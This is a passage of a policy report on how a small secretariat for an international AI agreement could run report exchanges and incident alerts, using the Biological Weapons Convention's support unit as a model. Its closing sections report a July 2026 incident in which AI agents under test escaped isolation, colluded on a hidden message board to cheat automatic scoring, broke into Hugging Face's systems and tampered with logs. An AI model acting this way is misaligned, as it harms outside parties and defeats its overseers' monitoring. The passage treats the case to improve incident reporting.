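The working group on strengthening the treaty is open to the same states and also works by consensus. It confirmed its rules of procedure once, at its first session in March 2023, and has kept them. By the middle of August 2026 it had spent 50 working days on substance, according to CBW Events. Russia may have cared more about keeping the working group going, so the comparison doesn't prove that confirming the rules only once made the difference. Still, the yearly meeting, unlike the working group, gives every party a new chance to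 block the rules each December.

Russia's objection stopped the discussion, but each year the parties still agreed on a short report with the dates of the next meetings. The ISU carried on because the 2022 Review Conference had given it a five-year mandate. If the mandate had needed renewing every year, its renewal would have depended on three blocked meetings in a row. A long mandate gives an office good protection against this, even if states would rather not make it permanent.

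### The unit behind the talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2009 its parties set up a support unit in the same UN office as the ISU, with much the same administrative duties. The unit's staff prepare meetings and documents and pass information between governments.

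Since 2017 this unit has assisted a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The states that created the unit in 2009 gave it a general duty to service the meetings that the parties called. That duty covered the new talks, so the states did not need to foresee the subject. In a field that changes as fast as AI, a general duty will probably stay useful longer than a list of today's concerns.

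The unit's part in the talks is small. The parties set the experts' mandate, and the diplomat who chairs the talks produces the drafts. The staff do not test weapons or decide whether they count as autonomous. The experts work by consensus, so even a larger or bolder unit could not have settled their disagreements. Governments looking for a model for an AI office would find that this unit helps states talk about AI weapons but has no technical role in assessing them.

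### Narrow or wide

The main argument for a narrow mandate is that it helps states trust the secretariat. A government is more likely to send a candid report to an office that cannot use it as evidence, and both sides in a dispute can work with staff who have never taken a position on it. Consent matters too, because states can refuse to recognise a power they did not clearly grant when its use hurts them. When the parties renewed the ISU's mandate in 2011 and 2022, they recorded each time that it had "successfully discharged its mandate". That is evidence of trust, though states may also keep an office because it never challenges them.

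People who want a wider mandate usually argue that a narrow one is slow to change. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can change the ISU's tasks at a Review Conference every five years. The working group's chair warned in August 2026 that some of the group's proposals might have to wait for the 2032 conference unless the parties found a way to act on them in 2027. An AI agreement updated that slowly would still be using a definition of a serious incident written for models several generations old.

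Early warning is another reason. Staff who receive every report are best placed to notice when three countries describe the same unusual failure, but a mandate like the ISU's does not task them with looking for such patterns. But the staff of a four-person office would rarely have the expertise to be sure that a warning was right, and a false alarm could lose the office the confidence of the state concerned for years.

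The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the speed comes from steps that need no judgement. A secretariat can automatically forward notices, ask for missing entries and publish lists of late reports, but deciding that a government has broken its commitments takes judgement. A small AI secretariat should probably have wide automatic duties and no authority to judge compliance. Some governments will resist even this, as the 2006 negotiations showed, but they will have to argue against reminders rather than inspections.

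### Model clauses for an AI agreement

These clauses assume an agreement with a small secretariat, a yearly meeting and a periodic Review Conference. The time limits are suggestions.

1. *The Secretariat shall service every meeting that the parties call, and perform the tasks in Annex A and any others that the parties assign to it. Each decision that adds a task shall name the staff and money for it.* In 2006 the parties wrote a closed list and then had to rely on one elastic item to go beyond it. In 2011 they added work without posts, and in 2022 a post without work.

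2. *Without waiting for a request, the Secretariat shall remind each party before and after a report falls due, ask for any missing entry, and forward every incident notice to all national contact points within 24 hours. It shall not state whether a party has complied.* The ISU never received the power to write to states whose reports were late. The second sentence is there for the governments that blocked it.

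3. *The Secretariat shall continue until the parties decide to close it. The parties shall review Annex A every two years, and the existing tasks shall stand until they agree on new ones.* This would have removed the danger to the ISU in 2016 and again in 2021. If some states insist on an end date, it should fall one year after the next Review Conference closes, whenever that is. A delay could not then shut the office by accident, although a deadlock still could.

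4. *The parties shall take any decision on the Secretariat's mandate separately from other decisions.* The renewal of 2022 survived the failure of the declaration because it was in a different text. The proposal to let the ISU continue by default is more exposed, since it belongs to a long report that the working group must adopt as a whole.

5. *The head of the Secretariat shall send all parties a written report each year. Parties may comment in writing within 60 days, and the head shall circulate the comments with a reply, whether or not a meeting takes place.* The ISU wrote its reports from 2023 to 2025, but the parties had no working meeting at which to answer them.

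6. *The rules of procedure that the parties adopt at their first conference shall govern every later meeting until the parties amend them.* Consensus is easiest to find at the start, when governments still want the agreement to exist. The yearly meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention had to find it again each time.

7. *An observer admitted to one meeting may attend later ones unless the parties decide otherwise. The chair shall put a dispute about any observer to a majority vote, and other business shall continue in the meantime.* Permanent rules alone would not have been enough, because a state could have moved its objection from the rules to the individual applications. The point matters more for AI, since much of the knowledge that delegates need is in companies and testing institutes that can attend only as observers. Governments that refuse any majority vote might still accept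 the first sentence.

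## Running a yearly exchange of reports

Six of the eleven tasks the parties gave the ISU in 2006 concern the reports they send each other every year. These reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), are the Biological Weapons Convention's only formal tool for openness. The parties exchanged them for twenty years without a permanent secretariat and have now done so for almost twenty years with one, so comparing the two periods gives some idea of what a small office adds.

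### Filling in a return

A report, or return, consists of a cover sheet and six forms, lettered A to G without D. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes their contents. On Form A, a government lists its highest-security laboratories and describes any research programme on defence against biological weapons. Form B covers unusual outbreaks of disease, and Form C covers the country's efforts to encourage scientists to publish their work. Form E covers laws, Form F covers past weapons or defence programmes, and Form G covers factories that make human vaccines. For each form, an official can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on the cover sheet instead of filling it in, so a valid return may be one page long.

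The return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. The ISU reminds the national contact points by mid-January. A contact point is often an official in a foreign ministry, who has to get the facts from colleagues in health, agriculture and defence. Most contact points e-mail the finished return to the ISU as a PDF, and some enter it online. The ISU also accepts paper copies with a formal diplomatic note, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. The staff put each return on a website in the language it arrived in, and the government that sent it chooses whether the public or only the other parties can read it.

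Daniel Feakes, the ISU's chief, described how contact points cope with this in an August 2025 briefing (transcript in United Nations 2025). About 60 of them had answered questions at a workshop in Geneva the year before. A third spent more than two weeks on the return, and 42 per cent had done the job for only one or two years. Almost half wanted at least some guidance. Many contact points also have no legal authority to make other ministries answer them, and a secretariat cannot give them that authority.

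By January 2022, fifteen years after the parties had agreed that each should appoint a contact point, 129 of the 183 had done so. The yearly reminder therefore had no official recipient in the other 54 countries.

### From printed volumes to a website

The parties agreed on four kinds of report in 1986 and left the details to a meeting of experts the following spring. Those experts wrote the first forms and chose the April deadline. In 1991 the parties added the cover sheet and the forms on laws, past programmes and vaccine factories. The United Nations had said that its regular budget would not cover the cost of this work, and the parties had made no explicit promise to pay for it themselves.

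Until 2006, staff of the UN's disarmament office combined the reports into a single document, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages. They printed it and sent copies to the parties' diplomatic missions. They had no explicit authority to remind a government that its report was late or to help it write one.

The ISU replaced the printed volumes with a password-protected website in 2007. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reported that December that four governments had not wanted their returns on the website. One changed its mind, and the staff distributed the other three governments' returns on a CD-ROM. An electronic platform followed in 2018, with money from Germany and the European Union, and the unit rebuilt it in 2024 with further donations. The platform now holds more than 2,300 returns, which users can search and machine-translate between the six UN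 languages.

The forms have hardly changed since 1991, when no one had yet sequenced the complete genome of a bacterium. The parties made small revisions in 2011, when they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, and have agreed on none since.

### Participation since 2003

Seventeen states sent a return in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, then fell over several years to 35 in 2003. The table starts at that low point. It gives percentages of the states that were parties in each year, and the number of parties is approximate for the earliest row.

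| Year of submission | Returns | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 35 | about 150 | 23% |
| 2006, last year before the ISU | 58 | 155 | 37% |
| 2007 | 66 | 159 | 42% |
| 2011 | 69 | 165 | 42% |
| 2015 | 73 | 173 | 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | 178 | 47% |
| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

States submitted the record 113 reports in 2024, covering their activities in 2023. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) lists 113 for 2024 in its yearly counts, and Feakes gave the same figure in his briefing. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) describes the 113 reports as "covering activities in 2024", which would have made them due in April 2025. But it also gives 108 as the count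 for September 2025 and predicts a new record, which implies that the 113 came in an earlier year.

Late returns also change the totals. The ISU counted 61 returns for 2007 in its report that December, but its later table has 66. An office that publishes a participation rate should give the date of the count, or the latest year will usually look worse than it was.

### How much of the rise is due to the unit

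The reporting rate was the same in 2015 as in 2007, so creating the ISU did not by itself persuade many more governments to report. The number of reports had already risen by 23 in the three years before the unit opened. Its staff started work too late to send the reminder for April 2007, so their first was due for 2008, when the total fell from 66 to 63. That drop is too small to mean much, but reminders evidently weren't enough to increase reporting.

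The increase since 2020 is a better argument for the unit. The number of parties that had never sent a return fell by 27, from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, while the yearly total of returns rose by 28 between 2020 and 2024. The periods differ slightly, but the figures suggest that most of the growth came from governments reporting for the first time. The ISU had been trying to reach these governments, holding 55 training events since 2022.

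The treaty also gained 32 parties between 2006 and 2024, but this explains only a small part of the rise. If the share of parties submitting returns had stayed at 37 per cent, there would have been about 70 returns in 2024 instead of 113. The online platform probably explains little, because only 30 of the first 102 returns in 2025 came through it. Review Conferences draw attention to the subject, which may be why returns were high in 2016 and slightly lower in 2017. The pandemic may also have made ministries take biological risks more seriously, although nobody seems to have measured this.

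Feakes attributes the gains to the unit's outreach and a "heightened interest" among the parties. He has an obvious stake in this explanation, and it is almost impossible to test properly because 145 parties have sent someone to a training event, leaving few to compare them with. Still, the timing and the type of country both fit. Voluntary contributions paid for most of the outreach, and he warned that the gains could be reversed if the donors stopped. It seems likely that a small office can raise participation considerably when it has money to work with governments one at a time, and that it achieves much less by circulating notices.

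### Returns that few people read

As the total number of returns has grown, more have also arrived on time. The number that met the deadline rose from 17 in 2007 to 39 in 2020 and 67 in 2025, which is still only about a third of the parties.

The number of returns also doesn't show what is in them. A one-page return with every box ticked counts the same as a hundred pages on laboratories and defence research. The phrase "nothing new to declare" is a particular problem because governments use it differently, and a reader may have to search several earlier returns to find the last real answer. The ISU has been telling the parties about such problems with the cover sheet since at least 2018. It also pointed out that two sub-questions in Form A have no matching boxes on the cover sheet, so its own statistics are less accurate than they could be.

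In 2025, governments closed 65 per cent of returns to the public, so that only other parties could read them. The proportion has been around 60 per cent or more since 2017. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's public *CBM Report Submissions* page still lists which states have reported each year.

Even the officials who have access to the returns seldom read them. At the Geneva workshop, 29 per cent of those who answered said they never looked at other countries' returns, another 30 per cent hardly did, and only 7 per cent read them regularly. These were contact points who had come to a meeting about the Convention, so officials elsewhere probably read even less. The parties have no regular occasion to discuss the returns together, though 77 per cent of those who answered thought it would be useful.

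The ISU also may not analyse the returns for the parties. *BWC confidence building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, most of them from national delegations, lists the lack of analysis among the main reasons why the exchange has been of limited value. The other reasons are low participation, restricted access and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. When the parties gave the ISU its tasks in 2006, reading dozens of returns in six languages would have been a lot of work for its three staff. Software can now translate and compare a hundred returns in an afternoon, so the remaining obstacle is that the parties have not allowed the ISU to analyse them.

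Switzerland asked in August 2025 for the ISU to report on the quality of returns as well as their number, so that parties could see trends. Iran wanted the wording to state more clearly where the unit's information would come from, and to rule out public sources such as news reports and scientific papers. If the unit could use only what governments reported about themselves, it could show that a form was blank but not that a laboratory had been left out.

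Updating the forms has proved just as difficult. Russia wants governments to report their military biological work in other countries and to list factories that make animal vaccines. *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates could not agree in February 2026 on whether to mention such past proposals in a paragraph on improving the system. Russia was still pressing the point in August, according to CBW Events. Under the October 2025 United Nations draft, the parties would review the forms every five years, but one objection could still stop any change.

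Longer forms might also reduce the number of reports submitted. Bhutan, which reported every year from 2017 to 2021, told the other parties that small states lack resources more than political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Japan has promoted a gradual approach in which a newcomer sends whatever forms it can complete. A country might submit only its list of laws in the first year and add other forms later (BWPP 2023). This gets more governments started, but it makes the participation rate a weaker measure of how much they have disclosed.

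### Legal duties to report under two other treaties

Governments disagree about whether CBMs are voluntary or whether the 1986 decision created some political obligation to take part. In August 2025 several delegations supported settling this by making the returns mandatory. Experience with other treaties suggests that this would help less than they hope.

The Arms Trade Treaty obliges its parties to report their exports and imports of conventional weapons by 31 May each year. More than four-fifths of the parties that owed a report for 2015 sent one. By the early 2020s the share had fallen to between 60 and 65 per cent, and more governments were asking to keep their reports private. The treaty has a small secretariat and a binding duty to report, yet this rate was roughly the same as the one the Biological Weapons Convention reached in 2024 without a binding duty. Part of the decline may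 be due to the order in which states joined, since the first parties to a treaty tend to be the most enthusiastic.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Each party must send a first report within 180 days of joining and an update by 30 April every year. Around nine in ten parties have sent the first report, sometimes years late, but in a typical recent year only half to two-thirds sent the update. The first report describes a country's stocks and contaminated land, and many governments may feel they have little to add afterwards. This treaty also has a small support unit, whose staff follow a yearly work plan and budget that the parties approve, according to the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

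These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the reports differ in length and in how much they reveal. A list of arms sales, for example, may embarrass a government more than a list of vaccine factories. Still, all three treaties have ended up with reporting rates of about 60 per cent, so anyone designing a new exchange should have a good reason to assume that nearly every party will report each year.

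National reports under the Arms Trade Treaty have more readers. Researchers outside government have published a yearly study of the treaty since 2015, most recently ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026). They use the public national reports to compare countries and point out gaps. Their work costs the treaty's secretariat almost nothing, and no government can accuse the secretariat of writing it. But they can do it only where national reports are public, which is a strong reason to make publication the default.

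### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

Companies hold most of the facts about AI that other governments would want to know, and one reporting scheme already collects information directly from companies. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, as part of its Hiroshima Process. The G7 then asked the OECD to design a way for companies to report on how they follow the code.

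The OECD tested a draft with companies in 2024 and launched the framework in February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas: how they identify risks, how they manage risks and secure their systems, what they disclose about their models, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they mark AI-made content, what safety research they support, and how their work serves wider human interests. Most answers are free text. The OECD publishes them on a public website and asks companies to update them every year. Nobody inspects the companies to confirm their answers.

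Thirteen companies had promised to take part by the launch. Six were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and seven were Japanese. Neither Meta nor any Chinese company was among the thirteen. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring.

It is hard to say whether twenty is a good result, because the scheme has no list of organisations that ought to report. The ISU can calculate a reporting rate because it knows how many states belong to the treaty. Under the OECD framework, any organisation that develops advanced AI may answer, including small firms, and a large company that does not answer is not recorded as missing. An AI agreement between states could avoid this problem by having each government name the companies in its country that the rules cover.

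Unlike the ISU, the OECD's staff were free to analyze the reports they received. In September 2025 they published an analysis of all twenty. The analysis found that companies described a range of ways to test for risks, such as having people try to make a system misbehave, but that tools for marking AI-made content were still mostly confined to some large firms. An analyst can find broad patterns like these in free text, but it is much harder to tell from two free-text reports whether one company tests more thoroughly than another, or whether either has become less thorough since last year.

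### A one-page return for an AI agreement

The form below is an example for an agreement with promises like those in the Paris Call, on evaluation, disclosure, shutdown and alerts. "Covered models" are those above a level of capability or computing power that the parties have set. Each government fills in the form, using information from its companies, so that whoever is responsible for the report has a legal duty to the other parties.

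| Field | What the government enters | What a small office can check | What needs outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact point | Office, names, day and night numbers | Whether a test message gets a reply | Nothing |
| 2. Law | Relevant laws and regulators, with links | Whether the links work and what is new | Whether the law does what the agreement requires |
| 3. Developers | Every company that trained or released a covered model | Whether a company on last year's list has disappeared without explanation | Whether any company is missing |
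| 4. Evaluations | Each covered model, its release date, who tested it, link to results | Whether each model has results in the standard format | Whether the tests were demanding enough |
| 5. Shutdown | Date of each developer's last shutdown test | Whether the date falls within the year | Whether the procedure would work in an emergency |
| 6. Incidents | Number of notices sent, by class | Whether the number matches the office's own log | Whether some other event deserved a notice |
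| 7. Computing sites | Number above an agreed size | Whether there is an entry | Whether the number is plausible, given power use and chip sales |
| 8. Assistance | Help the country wants or can offer | Whether any request matches an offer | Nothing |

Suppose a country with two developers submits this form on 15 April. It names three covered models but gives test results for only two. The office's software detects the gap and sends a standard query the same day. The government replies that the third set of results is confidential and marks the entry "withheld", and the office publishes it that way. The government also reports zero incidents, but the office's log includes one notice from the government the previous June. The website displays both numbers side by side, and any party can ask for an explanation.

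The staff need little knowledge of AI for this work, but the parties must first authorise the queries and the public display of mismatches, even for governments that would rather not have theirs shown. According to Pearson, negotiators in 2006 dropped a draft sentence that would have had the ISU write to states whose reports were a month overdue, so some resistance is likely even if the software applies the same rules to every country.

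The form should also show why a box is empty. A government could enter "none", "unchanged since" with a year, or "withheld", which would avoid the confusion over "nothing new to declare". Anything else would count as missing. The office could then publish how many governments sent a return and how many completed every field. Newcomers could begin with the contact point and the law, which few governments would find difficult, without being counted as having reported in full.

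Everything on the form would be public unless the government restricted a particular field. Governments would be most likely to restrict the number of computing sites, since some will regard it as a military matter. Test results could contain details that help attackers, so the public version might give only the tester's name and the date, while the other parties would see the full results.

The timing of reports needs more thought for AI than it did for biology. If governments report each April on the previous calendar year, a model that comes out in January 2027 will first appear in April 2028, when several newer models will probably have replaced it. Governments should therefore update the entries on developers and evaluations within, say, 30 days of a release, and use the yearly return to confirm that the list is complete. Laws and assistance change slowly enough for a yearly update.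 The agreement should also set a due date for a new party's first return. When Germany asked Feakes about this in August 2025, he had no precise answer and said it depended partly on the state concerned.

The last column of the table would take the most staff time. A specialist may easily spot a missing developer, because large training runs use a lot of electricity and many thousands of chips, but judging an evaluation could take several people weeks for each model. To reduce the work, the national AI institutes could read a random sample of the evaluations each year and publish comments under their own names. An institute should not review models from its own country. The developer's government would also have to agree in advance to give the reviewers access to any restricted results. Otherwise, the sample would contain only the models that companies were happy to show.

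## Handling incidents and accusations

A yearly return describes events that are already months old. When something goes wrong, or one government accuses another, somebody has to pass on the alert, bring the parties together, arrange help and find out what happened. These four jobs need different powers and people. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) helps with the meetings but does very little of the other three jobs.

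### Who does each job under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Convention has no alert system. Under a separate agreement, a government that finds a dangerous outbreak has to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing it. The other parties to the Convention may read about the outbreak in the following April's return.

In Article V, the parties promise to "consult one another" about any problem, and the Review Conferences of 1980, 1986 and 1991 built a procedure on that promise. A party that wants a formal consultative meeting applies to Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which keep the treaty's official papers as its depositaries. The depositaries must hold an informal meeting about the arrangements within 30 days and the formal one within 60, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022).

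Under Article VI of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council does not have to start one. Zanders (2023) points out in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that a complaint takes the matter away from the other parties, and that no rule returns it to them afterwards.

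Under Article VII, the parties promise to help another party if the Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger. A permanent member could therefore veto that decision. In 2016 the parties supported creating a database of available help. If the ISU were told to build it, a victim could look for offers without waiting for the Council.

The UN Secretary-General can also investigate, under a mechanism separate from the treaty. The General Assembly and the Security Council approved it in the late 1980s, after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq War. Any UN member can ask for an investigation, and UNODA keeps a list of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. The mechanism covers only the alleged use of weapons, so the Secretary-General cannot use it to investigate a suspicious research programme. Investigators also need permission to enter a country. Secretaries-General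 have used the mechanism for chemical weapons, most recently in Syria in 2013, but never for biological ones.

| Job | Who is responsible | What the ISU does | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on an alert | Nobody under the Convention | Puts yearly outbreak reports online | No alert system to use |
| Bring the parties together | Depositaries, under Article V | Acts as secretary, sends letters, posts documents | 1997 and 2022 |
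| Arrange help | Security Council and willing parties, under Article VII | No operational role | Never |
| Find out what happened | Security Council, under Article VI; Secretary-General, for alleged use | Nothing | One complaint to the Council, in 2022; no investigation |

### Cuba's complaint in 1997

In December 1996 Cuban officials found a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, in Matanzas province. They linked it to an American anti-drug aircraft that had crossed the island in October, and on 26 December they asked the United States to explain. The United States replied in February that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below and released smoke to mark the American aircraft's position.

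Cuba was not satisfied, and on 30 June 1997 it asked Russia to call a formal meeting. Ian Soutar, a British ambassador, chaired the meeting, which opened in Geneva on 25 August. The ISU did not exist yet, so an official from a UN disarmament training programme served as secretary, according to the BWC *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997). Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to argue their case, followed by a further statement, according to the UNOG Library, the UN's library in Geneva. Cuba wanted an investigation, which the United States opposed.

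Soutar told reporters that the flight and the infestation had both certainly happened, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them, according to a news report archived by FAS. Some parties thought the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult, while others thought it had left questions open. They compromised by inviting governments to send written observations within a month. Zanders counts twelve that did so, while the UNOG Library counts thirteen. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all the parties that a definitive conclusion had not been possible, partly because of the "technical complexity" of the subject and "the passage of time".

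The process took 168 days from Cuba's request and almost a year from its first question. Genetic tests on the insects might have shown where they came from, but neither government asked for any. Cuba then dropped the matter. The Trench describes the meeting as a success at managing the conflict, though not at resolving it.

### Russia's complaint in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and soon claimed that captured documents proved the United States was funding a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Many of the documents had been on public websites for years, according to Zanders. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The Americans replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were largely unreadable, and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29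 June it requested a formal meeting.

The parties had written no rules for such meetings after 1997, so they first had to agree on a chair and a procedure, which they did at an informal meeting on 27 July, two days before the deadline. The ISU wrote to all the parties about the arrangements on 5 August, according to UNODA. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, also two days before its deadline, but only for a brief procedural session without interpreters. The real discussion began on 5 September.

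The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists Feakes, the ISU's chief, as the meeting's secretary. Delegates from 89 of the 184 parties met in private, and the UN put their papers online during the week. Only governments that took part had to pay for the meeting, which gave the others a small reason to stay away. Russia, Ukraine and the United States set out their positions, and 42 parties made statements. The Russian delegation kept adding new accusations, so Ukraine and the United States could never finish answering. On the first day of the September session, delegates discovered that the Russian delegation was already looking for co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome.

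The meeting ended on 9 September, 72 days after the request, without consensus on any conclusion. On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council, the first time any party had used Article VI. Russia proposed a commission of the Council's fifteen members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to report by 30 November. On 2 November two members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained. Zanders thinks the Council treated this as a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply, but lawyers for at least one permanent member disagreed. A future complainant therefore cannot be sure whether a permanent member could veto an inquiry.

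UNODA officials told the Council that they had no evidence of a weapons programme in Ukraine, and no mandate or capacity to investigate. Russia replied that UNODA was relying on Ukraine's own yearly returns, which UNODA could not verify. Russia's argument was self-serving, but it was right about the returns, and a secretariat that only collects declarations cannot clear a falsely accused government.

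The obstacle in both years seems to have been the consensus rule, not the staff, who met tight deadlines and produced the papers. The accuser and the accused each had to agree to any conclusion. The arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat had predicted this in 1972, when he wrote that direct consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations" and does not work between hostile ones. A secretariat could still improve the chances of reaching a conclusion by getting the parties to agree on a chair and rules before anyone makes a complaint, and by asking both sides on the first day to preserve their evidence.

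### Contact points that have to answer quickly

Sixty days may be acceptable for calling a meeting but is far too long for issuing a warning. The nuclear and cyber arrangements handle warnings separately from meetings, although they have very different resources.

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until instruments at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation two days later. By the end of October, a treaty on early notification was in force. It requires a government to "forthwith" tell countries that may be affected by a nuclear accident, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each party and the Agency must keep a contact point available at all times.

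The Agency has run this work from an Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna since 2005. On a normal night the centre's specialists are on call at home. In an emergency it can bring in trained colleagues from the rest of the Agency, which has about 2,500 staff. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it worked around the clock for 54 days. In its simplest exercises, the centre checks whether contact points answer a message. The largest exercises, held every few years, simulate a severe accident. The one in Romania in June 2025 lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries.

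Fukushima also showed how hard it is for an office to just forward messages. In the first days the Agency mostly passed on what Japan had confirmed, and governments complained that they needed to know what was likely to happen next. That September its members asked the staff to also analyse the possible consequences of any future emergency. The Agency had nuclear engineers who could do this. An AI office would probably face the same demand in its first serious case, but a staff of four generalists could not meet it.

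The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents is closer to what a small office could run. Government experts proposed exchanging contact points and creating a directory in reports of 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026). States did not agree to set up the directory until 2022. UNODA invited nominations in January 2024, and 92 states had responded by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*. By October 2025 more than 120 had, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), which left about a third of UN members still missing.

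The directory lists diplomats and technical experts. UNODA maintains it, but governments use it to contact each other directly. It costs little to run, and messages don't have to wait until officials in New York are awake. However, UNODA may never learn of an incident, in which case it cannot warn a third country that has the same problem.

A list like this is of little use if the telephone numbers are wrong. UNIDIR (2023) surveyed existing networks and found that a few secretariats run "ping" tests, in which they send a message and measure how long each contact point takes to reply. UNODA planned its first for 10 June 2024. Most states had appointed contacts and taken part by the time it announced a simulation exercise for early 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. Participation is the easiest result to publish, for these tests and for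 the nuclear exercises, but it shows little about how quickly contacts reply. An AI secretariat should publish how many contact points answered within an hour and run some tests at night and on weekends.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

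The best independent account comes from a joint investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents, each meant to be working alone, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

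The dates matter most for a secretariat. The attack peaked between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on Thursday 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On Sunday 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on Monday they realised that their own agents were probably the attackers. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on Tuesday.

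Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged odd activity, which responders traced to the agents' use of a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Whether an office would have heard about it

No international AI secretariat existed to receive a notice. Even if one had existed, governments might not have notified it, because they can pass on only what they know, and the main reporting laws did not clearly require OpenAI to tell them anything.

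California requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or very large financial losses. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that such tests get the order wrong, because nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive until somebody has collected the information a report is supposed to provide.

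European law has a different gap, because its duty to report serious incidents begins only once a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a related case in which OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German website for two months and left about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered the posts. OpenAI eventually sent the European Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when.

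An AI agreement therefore needs its own definition of a reportable incident, and parties need domestic laws that match it. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or that show a failure of safety or security. The break-in would have met all three conditions. The definition should also include unreleased models, since companies often test their most capable systems months before releasing them.

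### The first hour

Suppose a four-person office had existed under an agreement with such a definition, and the United States had sent it a notice on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement. Both companies are American, so no other government could have sent one.

The duty officer would first call the American contact point back, on the number in the office's own directory, to make sure the notice was real. The officer would then give the notice a reference number, mark the source of the attack "unknown" and forward it unchanged to every national contact point. This takes less than an hour and requires no knowledge of AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already told customers to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, advice that many recipients could use.

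A standard request to preserve records could go out with the notice. This would have been useful here, because the agents had tried to tamper with logs of their own actions. The office could not have said whether the attack was over, how serious it was or who was behind it, and Hugging Face did not know all of that either.

### The first day

By the next morning the staff could list which contact points had acknowledged the notice and telephone the others. They could also ask the American contact point for whatever the notice had left out, such as whether other companies' systems were affected.

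A secretariat's most valuable step would have been to ask every government with a large AI developer whether any company in its country recognised the activity. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, the two companies quickly found that they were looking at the same events. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July and had agreed to share it, a routine question might have connected the two companies three days earlier. Those days mattered because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. But OpenAI might have answered "no" in good faith, since its security staff had not yet made the connection.

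The office could also have helped Hugging Face get quick approval to use commercial AI models in its response. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face the access it needed, after the worst was over. A secretariat could keep a list of people at each developer who can approve such access for a victim at short notice.

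No four-person office could have done the analysis. It needed security specialists with access to Hugging Face's records, and the company had hired outside experts to help. National AI institutes might have lent specialists if the company and the American government had agreed.

### The first month

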